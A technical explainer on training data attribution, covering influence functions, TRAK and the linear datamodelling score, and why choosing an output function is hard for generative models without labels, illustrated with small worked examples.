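# Data attribution for generative models: defining a training example's influence without ground-truth labels

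## How attribution works when each example has a label

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example or group of examples affected a given behaviour of a trained machine learning model. Developers use it to find mislabelled or harmful data and to debug models, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds credit and compensation for rights holders as uses. The mathematics comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s worked out how much a single observation can change a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They studied classifiers, which sort images, emails or hospital patients into a fixed set of classes.

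Much of the current interest in attribution is in generative models, which produce text, images or sound, but attribution is harder to define for these models. With a classifier, researchers can compare the model's answer about a test photograph with the correct one and see whether changing the training data made it better or worse. A generated picture has no correct answer to compare it with, so researchers have to choose what to measure. They developed the basic definitions of attribution on labelled data, where the label largely determines what to measure.

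### The retraining counterfactual

Take a training set S of N examples, x₁ to x_N. For a classifier each example is a pair, an input such as a photograph together with its correct class, and x_j stands for the whole pair. A training procedure turns S into a model, and the model amounts to a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ(S). Now delete x_j and run the same procedure on the rest. The new parameters, θ(S∖x_j), are a retraining counterfactual: the model that the same procedure would have produced from a dataset with some data removed. When the missing part is exactly one example, or one defined unit of data such as all the photographs of one person, the usual name is leave-one-out. (Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data differ a little; the definitions below treat the outcome as fixed.)

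Comparing the two lists of parameters number by number would reveal little, since networks with quite different parameters can behave alike. The comparison has to be about behaviour, and that takes an output function f(z, θ), a rule that turns an item of interest z and a set of parameters into a quantity, usually a single number. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the same thing a measurement function, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, call it a target function. The influence of x_j on z is then

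f(z, θ(S)) − f(z, θ(S∖x_j)).

A positive value means f is higher with x_j in the training set than without it. Some papers, including *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), subtract in the opposite order, which flips every sign but doesn't change the magnitudes.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the definition of a training example's influence into three parts: the behaviour being measured, the intervention on the example, and the process that turns the intervention into a new model. Changing any one of these can reorder the training examples even when every quantity is exact, so two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. One of the paper's experiments, on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, compared deleting an example with giving it extra weight. The two rankings were nearly the same when the extra weight was tiny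 (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order), but the correlation fell to 0.77 as the weight grew.

### What the label settles

An image classifier returns a probability for each of its classes. Suppose there are three classes and the test photograph is labeled "cat". One model was trained on all of S, and the other on S without x_j. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

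| Class | Probability, trained on S | Probability, trained without x_j | log[p/(1−p)], trained on S | log[p/(1−p)], trained without x_j | Influence of x_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 | +0.98 |
| dog | 0.10 | 0.30 | −2.20 | −0.85 | −1.35 |
| fox | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.20 | 0 |

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-odds, log[p/(1−p)], as the output function for classifiers, where p is the probability of the correct class. Here the label is "cat", so the influence of x_j is the value in the "cat" row, +0.98. Without the label, the table gives three candidate answers for the same deletion, one positive, one negative and one zero.

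The label also determines whether a change in the log-odds is an improvement. The photograph shows a cat, so if x_j raised the log-odds for "cat", it helped. The photograph and label don't depend on the model and stay the same after retraining, so any difference in f comes from the two models.

One reason to use log-odds instead of the plain probability is that probabilities bunch up near 1. A move from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds. Park and colleagues had a more technical reason. The standard training loss for a classifier, the cross-entropy, is −log p, which becomes log[1 + exp(−f)] in terms of the log-odds f. This is the loss of ordinary two-class logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula. A problem with a thousand classes therefore reduces to one with two classes, correct and incorrect. Park and colleagues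 write that this step works because "we always have labels available (even for test examples)".

Even when each example has a label, the ranking of training examples can depend on which output function is measured. Li and colleagues applied one training step to the same clothing classifier on each candidate example and recorded the exact change in several output functions. Ranking the examples by their effect on the loss gave exactly the same order as ranking them by their effect on a "soft margin", which is a strictly monotone function of the loss. The order changed with a hard margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class (correlation 0.75), and changed much more with the raw score of the correct class before the model converts scores to probabilities (0.41). They also prove that two output functions rank training examples identically if one always rises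 when the other does, which explains the exact match. The log-odds, the probability and the negative of the loss all rise together, but the raw score can rise without them, because adding the same amount to the score of every class leaves every probability unchanged.

These differences can matter in practice. Li and colleagues used attribution to look for mislabeled examples in an image dataset where a fifth of the labels were deliberately wrong. Random picking scored 0.20. TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities over the course of training, scored 0.35 with the loss as the output and 0.60 with the raw score. The same switch lowered the score of a method based on influence functions from 0.54 to 0.42. So even with labels there is no single best f, but the label narrows the options to a handful of closely related numbers, all about the correct class.

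### Estimating the effect without retraining

Exact leave-one-out requires retraining the model once for every training example, which is slow for a small image classifier and impractical for a large generator. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation on the model already trained.

Assume that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over the training set,

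L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(x_n, θ),

where ℓ(x_n, θ) is the loss on a single example. The trick is to fade x_j out gradually instead of deleting it at a stroke. For a small number ε, let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

L(θ) − ε ℓ(x_j, θ).

At ε = 0, this is the original problem. At ε = 1/N, the subtracted term exactly cancels x_j's share of the average, which removes the example from the problem.

The next step is to find how the minimum moves as ε grows from zero. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes with one entry per parameter, is zero:

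∇L(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓ(x_j, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε − ∇ℓ(x_j, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_j, θ*).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ*. The gradient ∇ℓ(x_j) points in the direction in which the loss on x_j rises fastest. Training on x_j opposes movement in that direction, so reducing its weight lets the parameters move that way, by an amount that depends on how sharply the loss on the other examples curves.

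Following this straight line all the way to ε = 1/N gives an estimated parameter change of H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_j)/N. Multiplying by the gradient of the output function turns it into a change in f:

f(z, θ(S∖x_j)) − f(z, θ(S)) ≈ ∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_j) / N.

This is the effect of removing x_j, so the influence as defined earlier is its negative. If f is a loss, a positive effect means that removing x_j would raise the loss on z, so x_j was helping. Sign conventions vary in this literature. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to adding weight, which puts a minus sign in front, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain this in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. The estimate for a group of examples is the sum of the individual estimates.

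A small example shows how the formula works and where it falls short. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the model is a single parameter θ, and the loss is ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 3, and H is 1. The gradient of the loss on the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that deleting it will shift θ by −3/4. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −1. The estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because H still includes the curvature that the deleted example contributed. With a thousand numbers instead of four, this error would be 0.1%.

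### The Hessian and its substitutes

Some methods leave H out and compare gradients directly. Koh and Liang tested this on a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image was scored as helpful, and every image with the other label as harmful. With the full formula, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image. Koh and Liang describe H as measuring the resistance of the other training points to the removal of one example. When the rest of the data barely constrains the parameters, removing one example can change them a lot.

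H is usually too large to compute directly. For a model with d parameters, it has d × d entries, and according to Koh and Liang, building and inverting it takes on the order of Nd² + d³ operations. With a hundred million parameters, a small language model by current standards, the matrix would have 10¹⁶ entries, so nobody writes it out in full. The formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ with a vector, so an iterative method can approximate H⁻¹∇f(z) once and reuse the result for every training example, with one dot product each. Another approach, K-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its block of the matrix by a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million.

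The derivation also assumes that θ* is a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches such a point, so the loss may curve downwards or be flat in some directions. H⁻¹ is then meaningless or does not exist. A common fix is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network as linear in its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. This matrix has no negative curvature, and adding a small constant to its diagonal, known as damping, makes it safe to invert.

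These repairs change what the formula estimates. Deng and colleagues, reviewing the evidence, report that influence functions in deep networks approximate, roughly, the effect of raising the loss on x_j while keeping the model's predictions and parameters close to their current values, rather than exact leave-one-out. Sindlinger and colleagues list the same change among their reasons for doubting that the method works as intended on language models.

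Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression for handwritten digits, trained on 55,000 images, and found that predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. On a small neural network whose training had not converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 over the hundred most influential examples. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and after each deletion they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch, which is an easier test. Deng and colleagues review later work that found the estimates sensitive to model size and training settings.

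### TRAK and the linear datamodelling score

TRAK, the method from Park and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by approximating the network as a logistic regression. It replaces f with a linear approximation around the trained parameters, so that each example's gradient ∇f serves as its input features. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so TRAK compresses the gradients with a random matrix that roughly preserves their inner products. It then applies the known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients. The full formula includes a correction for the curvature of the deleted example, which was missing from the estimate for the four numbers above. Park and colleagues found that this correction made little difference and dropped it. The remaining formula multiplies each training example's influence by one minus its correct-class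 probability, so examples that the model already classifies correctly with confidence get little influence. TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, then shrinks the scores towards zero so that the smallest become zero. On two standard tasks, it was about as accurate as a method that retrains thousands of models, while using between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing time.

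Most later papers measure an attribution method's accuracy with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. For one item z, LDS tests whether the method's scores predict how the model's output on z changes when the training set changes, though this measure has weaknesses.

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, S₁ to S_m, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the actual value f(z, θ(S_k)).
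3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the m actual values and the m predictions.

A method's LDS is the average of this correlation over many items z. The correlation depends only on the order of the values. Suppose four subsets give actual values of 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 1.1, and a method predicts 5.0, 3.1, 2.2 and 2.9. The predictions are far too large, but only one neighbouring pair is out of order, so the correlation is 0.8. A perfect ordering scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. In their tests, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each subset to average out the randomness, so one benchmark required 500 trained models.

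By this measure the estimates have improved a great deal since TRAK. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, differentiates through the whole training run, step by step, to find how the final output responds to the weight of each training example. It does not assume that training ended at a minimum. To test it, they fixed all the random choices in training, deleted random sets of 1% of the data from an image classifier's training set, and compared predicted with actual losses. The correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97. MAGIC needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard procedures need slight changes to do so. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) puts the computation for one such gradient at about that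 of training itself, and each item z needs its own gradient. Still, predicting the effect of small deletions on a chosen f in a fixed training run is now close to a solved problem, though accurate predictions don't show that f was the right thing to measure.

### Two kinds of generator

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One tokeniser that Sindlinger and colleagues used keeps "even" whole and splits "only" into "on" and "ly". Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every token that might come next. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define language modelling as predicting the next word or, equivalently, as assigning a probability to any text. The two come to the same thing because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones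 before. The training loss for a text x with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on is

ℓ(x, θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all positions t. If a three-token text gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.09 and the loss is −log 0.09, about 2.4. Each term in the sum is a classifier's cross-entropy, with the vocabulary as the set of classes and the token that really does come next in the training text as the label. To generate, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

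Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator in attribution research, work quite differently. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, give the standard account. Take a training image x and mix it with random noise at one of T levels:

x_t = a_t x + b_t ε.

Here ε is an array of random numbers from a bell curve, one for every pixel value (it has nothing to do with the small weight ε in the derivation above). The fixed coefficients a_t and b_t shift the balance from nearly all image at level 1 to nearly all noise at level T. The network receives the noisy image x_t and the level t, and returns a guess, ε_θ(x_t, t), at the noise that went in. Its training loss on x is the squared error of that guess, averaged over random levels and random noise:

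ℓ(x, θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

The task behind the denoising loss also has a right answer, which is the noise that was added. But this answer describes only the noise, and it changes each time new noise is drawn.

Generation runs the process backwards, starting from an array of pure noise at level T. At each level, the network predicts the noise in the current array. The software subtracts a suitable fraction of that prediction, rescales the result and, in the standard version, adds a small amount of fresh noise before moving down to the next level. After T steps, the array is an image. The sampling noise is all the random numbers used in the starting array and any later additions. A seed fixes these numbers, so the same model with the same seed and settings produces the same image.

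The derivation of the influence function requires parameters that minimise an average loss over examples, but it doesn't require labels. Both kinds of generator have such a loss, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues replace ℓ with the denoising loss, take H to be its Hessian, and arrive at the same expression, ∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_j)/N. The way the developers trained the generator determines H⁻¹ and ∇ℓ(x_j), but someone still has to define f when z is a model output.

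## What is missing when the model generates its own output

Researchers often say that choosing an output function f for a generated item is hard because the item has no ground truth. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites "the lack of clear labels or definitive ground truth". The phrase can mean two things, and only one of them concerns the choice of f.

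### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Ground truth can mean the correct answer for an item, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat, or the true list of training examples that influenced the model's output. A classifier's developers know the correct answers for their test photographs, but not which training images influenced each prediction. Developers of an image generator have neither kind of ground truth for a generated image, and Wang, Efros and colleagues write in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* that no method exists for obtaining the list of influential training images.

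In principle, leave-one-out retraining could produce the list. But measuring each change in behaviour requires f, and it is harder to choose f without a correct answer. Even a laboratory with enough computing power to retrain an image generator once for each of a billion training images might still not know which number to compare.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) addresses the missing list. It says that open-ended text has no tractable ground truth for attribution because it can mix facts, style and composition in ways that match no single training example. The paper contrasts this with fact tracing, where researchers ask which training texts taught a model a particular fact and can at least search for texts that state it. Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability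 of Variational Auto-Encoders*, addressed the missing answer. They studied generators that learn to compress images into short codes and to turn codes back into images. They noted that the usual attribution question, which training examples are most responsible for a prediction, relies on labels. They asked instead which examples most increase the likelihood of an item, or most reduce its loss where the likelihood is unavailable.

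### Generators do have training targets

Generative models do have labels in some sense. A language model's training target is the next token, and Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, count next-token prediction as supervised learning, alongside image classification. If a person wrote the text, the target has some authority, because the next word is a fact about the text whatever the model predicts.

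Generated text also supplies targets, but they come from the model. Suppose a language model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time, and this time it samples "Sydney". The loss on the generated text uses "Sydney" as the label. An encyclopedia article that gives the correct capital lowers the probability of "Sydney", so it raises this loss and is scored as a harmful example.

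For a diffusion model, the target is the added noise, so a researcher can compute the denoising loss on a generated image just as on a training image. But a small loss shows only that the network can remove noise from the image, which has little to do with whether it was the right image to generate. So f can always use a training target, but that target doesn't determine what the output should have been. Tailor and colleagues mention comparing the outputs of the original and retrained models directly, which requires no target.

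### The item comes from the model under study

Unlike a test photograph, which exists independently of the classifier, a generated image exists only because a model trained on the full training set S produced it. A model trained on less data might never have produced it. Researchers can either keep the image fixed and measure how well each model fits it, or let the retrained model generate its own image and compare the two images.

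In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) keep the generated image fixed and compare two diffusion models, one trained on all the data and one trained without a whole group of images, such as an artistic style. They score the image under each model with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the image's log-probability. They describe this as a comparison between models, not a causal claim about what would have happened to the individual image.

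Keeping the item fixed introduces a selection effect. The full model generated z, so z is more likely than a random image to be something to which that model gives a high probability. Averaged over everything the full model generates, the log-probability can only fall or stay the same when another model replaces it:

E[log p_full(z) − log p_retrained(z)] ≥ 0.

This average gap is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when the two models have the same output distribution. Individual generated items can still become more probable, but their average log-probability can't rise. This limit doesn't apply to photographs from outside the model, and deleting bad training data may well make good photographs more probable.

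Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed a similar asymmetry in diffusion models. Influence functions predicted that deleting some training examples would raise the loss on a generated image and that deleting others would lower it. When they retrained without those examples, the loss mostly rose. The inequality may not fully explain this result, because it concerns log-probabilities and they measured the denoising loss, but the direction of the change is consistent with it. They also mention that attribution methods can reach higher linear datamodelling scores on held-out images than on generated ones. A good score on held-out images may therefore overstate how well a method works on the generated images that people ask about.

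### An output has many aspects

For a classifier, a label picks out one number from the output. A generated colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and there is no label to show which ones matter. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) say in *The Journey, Not the Destination* that it is unclear which behaviour of a generative model to attribute and how to verify the result. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* gives the example of a generated watercolour of a dog, where one training image may have contributed mainly to the dog and another mainly to the watercolour style. A single score per training image could make the two look equally influential.

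An experiment in the same paper illustrates the conflict. The researchers trained a small diffusion model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, and then asked about red triangles, which were absent from the training set. The relevant training images for a red triangle are the blue triangles for shape and the red circles for colour. These groups have no image in common, so no single ranking can put both at the top. The paper's method ranks the images separately for each factor. About 92% of the top ten images in the shape ranking had the right shape, and about 94% of those in the colour ranking had the right colour. These figures measure agreement with the chosen categories, not the effect of retraining without those images.

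The same problem arises with text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on science questions, each with an answer and a written explanation. They gave some training examples wrong answers and others explanations that didn't fit the question, then tested whether attribution could find each kind of error. Four attribution methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 at detecting the wrong answers when f was a score for the answer token, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when f was the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for detecting the bad explanations. With it, a simple comparison of gradients scored 0.60, compared with 0.24 when f was a measure of the answer.

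Li and colleagues also tried averaging the loss over the whole response. This worked better for finding bad explanations than for finding wrong answers, probably because the answer is a small part of the response and so has little effect on the average. Similarly, a squared error summed over pixels can give a large plain background more weight than a small face. Measuring the whole output therefore still favours the aspects that take up more of it.

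### The output is random

The same generator can produce many images from one prompt, depending on the sampling noise, so anyone asking what the retrained model would have produced instead has to specify which of its possible images to use.

*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) tests attributions by retraining without the supposedly influential items, then generating again from the same noise and condition. This gives a single image to compare with the original, but the comparison still needs a measure of distance, because pixel values are continuous and almost any deletion will change the image slightly. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) defines the "counterfactual radius" of a generated item as the largest distance between it and any of its counterfactual versions. An item with a small enough radius counts as unattributable,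 because no deletion changes it much. The paper adds that the distance measure and the cut-off must depend on the context.

The other approach is to ignore the particular noise and measure the item's probability over all possible draws. The two approaches can disagree, because an item's probability can rise even when the noise that originally produced it now produces a different item.

Training is also random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that repeated training on identical data gives a spread of models, so f has one distribution of values before the deletion and another after it. Defining influence then requires choosing how to compare the two distributions. In a small regression problem, they found that deleting the 30th training point changed the average prediction most. The 31st point was the most influential by the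 Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. Deleting it changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs.

### No change counts as an improvement

Without a label, the sign of an influence score does not show whether a training example's effect is an improvement. If an example raises the probability of a generated watercolour of a dog, someone who likes the picture might call the example helpful, but a painter whose work the picture copies might not.

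Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* when they tried to find harmful training images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's loss depends on how well its images pass as real to the current discriminator. If the loss rises after a training image is deleted, the generator may have become worse, or the discriminator may have become better. Terashita and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with standard quality scores computed on many generated images. One of these, the inception score, uses a separate classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the images are. A training image is then harmful if deleting it improves the score, and removing the images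 they identified did improve the generators. But these scores measure the generator's overall quality, so a user who asks about one picture would need a different f.

Tailor and colleagues instead use a simplified statistical model of the network to measure how much more uncertain a prediction would be if some training data were missing. In that model, the uncertainty depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. The resulting score for a single example has no sign, so it can identify data that informed the prediction but can't separate data that supported the output from data that opposed it.

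### Is the question ill-posed?

The question "which training data produced this image?" is ill-posed as worded, because it leaves so much open that several answers are possible. In mathematics, a well-posed problem has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the inputs don't change it abruptly. A few decisions can make the wording precise enough to give the question a unique answer.

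Someone has to choose the output function f, the unit of removal U (an image, all the works of an artist, a class), and the treatment of randomness. The influence of U on z is then

E[f(z, θ(S))] − E[f(z, θ(S∖U))],

where E averages over whichever random choices in training and sampling are not held fixed. This quantity may cost far too much to compute, but it has a definite value.

Stability is harder to guarantee. If two training runs on the same data differ by more than the effect of deleting U, the result of a single retraining mostly reflects chance. A researcher can get a definite number by averaging over many runs or by fixing every random choice. These measure slightly different things, since the first gives the average effect of deleting U and the second gives its effect under one set of random choices.

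The question is therefore more accurately called underspecified, and the distinction affects how to read disagreements between methods. Li and colleagues call it "specification mismatch" when two methods estimate different quantities, and "approximation error" when a method estimates its chosen quantity badly. Only an approximation error means that a method is wrong. On the clothing classifier, they found that, with the same f, the exact effects of a single training step and the effects computed with the inverse Hessian gave nearly uncorrelated rankings.

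*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems whose later training data depend on their earlier behaviour. An attribution question about such a system is incomplete until it specifies the unit, the quantity of interest, and what happens to the later data after the deletion. According to the paper, disagreements in that literature are usually about which counterfactual is meant and seldom about the quality of the estimates. Attribution for a generator trained partly on its own earlier outputs would also require a decision about what happens to the later data.

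The choice of what to measure depends on the purpose of the attribution and can't be settled by technical argument. An engineer tracing a false statement has reason to measure the probability of that statement, while a painter worried about imitation has reason to measure style. Using the same model and training set, they could get different lists of influential examples, and both lists could be correct.

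### A generator with five training examples

A very small generator shows how far the answers can diverge even when every retraining is exact. The training data are the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Training consists of fitting a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, by computing the mean μ and the variance σ² of the data (dividing by the number of points). To generate, the model takes a random number u from a standard bell curve and returns

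z = μ + σu.

The mean of the five numbers is 4, the variance is 8, and σ is 2.828. If the noise u is 0.5, the generated item is 4 + 0.5 × 2.828 = 5.414.

Now compare three output functions. One is the item regenerated from the same noise. Another is the log-density of the original item, which plays the role of a log-probability for continuous numbers:

log p(z) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (z − μ)²/(2σ²).

The last is the squared distance (z − μ)² between the original item and the mean, a squared-error loss that ignores the spread of the model's outputs. Under the full model, 5.414 has a log-density of −2.084 and a squared distance of 2.

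Deleting the number 0 and refitting changes both the mean and the variance to 5, so σ is 2.236. The same noise now gives 5 + 0.5 × 2.236 = 6.118, 0.70 higher than before. But the original item, 5.414, is now much closer to the mean, and its log-density rises by 0.34 to −1.741. The table gives the results for all five deletions. Each change is the value after deletion minus the value before, so the influence defined earlier has the opposite sign.

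| Number deleted | New mean | New variance | Regenerated item | Shift of the item | Change in log-density of 5.414 | Change in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 6.118 | +0.70 | +0.34 | −1.83 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 5.979 | +0.56 | +0.03 | −1.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 5.581 | +0.17 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 8.75 | 4.979 | −0.44 | −0.13 | +1.66 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 4.118 | −1.30 | −0.22 | +3.83 |

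The numbers rank 8, 0, 2, 6, 4 by how far deleting each one moves the regenerated item, and 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 by how much deleting each one lowers the log-density of the original item. The rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.1. The number 0 drops from second place to last. Without it, the same noise would have given a noticeably different output, but the original output, 5.414, would have been about 41% more probable. Whether 0 helped to produce 5.414 therefore depends on which measure is used.

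The signed shifts in the table do fall in the same order as the changes in log-density, because an output on a number line can only move up or down. Images don't lie on such a line, so researchers comparing two images usually have only a distance, which corresponds to the size of the shift without its sign.

Squared distance ranks the numbers in the same order as log-density here, but the two measures differ on the number 4. Because 4 equals the mean, deleting it leaves the squared distance unchanged. However, deleting it raises the variance from 8 to 10, which makes the original item less probable and moves the regenerated one.

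Measured influence also depends on which property of the output is studied, whether the noise is fixed or averaged over, and whether examples are removed singly or together. If the property is how varied the generator's outputs are, 0 and 8 have equal influence, since deleting either lowers σ from 2.83 to 2.24, while deleting 4 raises it to 3.16. Deleting 0 raises the log-density of the item 5.414 by 0.34, but averaged over all possible noise, it lowers the log-density of the full model's outputs by 0.165. The inequality for generated items requires this average to fall. Deleting 0 and 8 together raises the log-density of 5.414 by 0.30, although the changes from deleting each separately add up to only 0.12.

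All of these numbers are exact, so none of the disagreement comes from poor estimation. By comparison, the influence function for log-density predicts changes of −0.11 for deleting 6 and −0.07 for deleting 8. The true values are −0.13 and −0.22, so the estimate gets the item's strongest supporter wrong. A better method would remove that approximation error, but the two exact rankings would still disagree.

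A nearby training example can oppose an item in larger models as well. Kong and Chaudhuri analysed mixtures of well-separated bell curves, with log-likelihood as the basis of f, and found that some of an item's strongest opponents can come from its own cluster. The pattern depends on the kind of model. In a kernel density estimator, which places a small bell curve on every training point, the nearest points support an item most and the farthest oppose it most. In a nearest-neighbour estimator, which estimates density from the distance to the k-th closest point, influence takes only two values, one for the k closest points and another for the rest.

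### The candidate output functions

Without a label, researchers have measured influence in several other ways. For diffusion models the log-probability is hard to compute, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider substitutes, including the denoising loss and the probability of the whole sequence of noisy images that led to the item. Lin and colleagues compare the noise predictions of the original and retrained models on the generated image. Their comparison, like the one between regenerated images, measures the distance between the two models' outputs instead of subtracting one number from another.

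| What is compared | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the item | Would the retrained model be less likely to produce this exact item? | Kong and Chaudhuri |
| ELBO of the item | The same question, answered through a lower bound on the log-probability | Murata and colleagues |
| Training loss on the item | Would the retrained model be worse at predicting the item's tokens, or the noise added to it? | Mlodozeniec and colleagues |
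| Probability of the sampling path | Would the retrained model be less likely to reach the item through the same noisy images? | Mlodozeniec and colleagues |
| The two models' predictions on the item | How far apart are the predictions, in whatever direction? | Lin and colleagues |
| Item regenerated from the same noise | What would have come out instead, and how different is it? | *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* |
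| Score for one aspect of the item | Which data account for this answer, object or style? | Li and colleagues |
| Property of many outputs | Would the generator as a whole behave differently? | Terashita and colleagues |

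## The probability of a generated text

For a language model, the log-probability of the item is the easiest of these output functions to compute, because the model assigns an exact probability to any text. (For generated images, researchers have to approximate it.) Let x be a prompt and y a completion with tokens y₁ to y_T. Then

f(θ) = log p_θ(y | x) = Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the completion. Each generated token takes the place of a label. Apart from the sign, f is the ordinary training loss on the completion, so ordinary training software can compute both f and its gradient.

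### What changes when the model wrote the text

The gradient of f is also a sum with one term per token:

∇f = Σ ∇ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. Raising the generated token's score raises its log-probability at a rate of one minus its probability. Raising any other token's score lowers the generated token's log-probability at a rate equal to the other token's probability. Generated tokens with a probability near one therefore add little to the gradient. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, "Canberra" had a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. The rate for the generated token's own score is 0.3 if the model generates "Canberra" and 0.8 if it generates "Sydney", so the wrong answer has the larger gradient.

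These formulas are the same whether a person or the model wrote the completion, but the averages differ. The slope for the score of "Canberra" is +0.3 when the model generates "Canberra", which has probability 0.7, and −0.7 when it generates anything else, so the average slope is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The average is also zero for every parameter and for completions of any length, provided that the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. For a given prompt, influence functions therefore give every training example an average influence of exactly zero over the model's own completions, and an example with positive influence on some of them must have negative influence on others. For a set of texts that people wrote on some subject, the average generally isn't zero, so a training example can raise the probability of the whole set.

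This is compatible with the earlier result that retraining can only lower the average log-probability of generated items, because that drop is a second-order effect and influence functions are first-order estimates. A high score on a sampled completion means that a training text made that completion more likely relative to the others the model could have produced, not that it made the model better at answering the prompt.

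### Influence functions on large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended this approach to large models. They used the log-probability of the whole completion as f and studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. For most of their experiments, they scored at least ten million training sequences of 512 tokens each. To make the computation feasible, they approximated the Hessian with a refinement of K-FAC and ignored the parameters outside one type of layer.

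Grosse and colleagues took many of their completions from a conversational assistant, which ran on a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four. The stand-in labels were therefore another model's output, so the cancellation described above doesn't apply. They note that their scores bear on which training texts made such a response possible before fine-tuning, not on why the assistant gave that response instead of another.

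An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a training sequence would multiply the completion's probability by e, about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence exceeded 1 for the eight completions whose scores they plotted. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the completion. They concluded that the completions drew on many training sequences rather than a handful. They checked the influence estimates on smaller models, against the more local effect that influence functions approximate in deep networks, but did not test their conclusion by retraining, which would have required too much computation.

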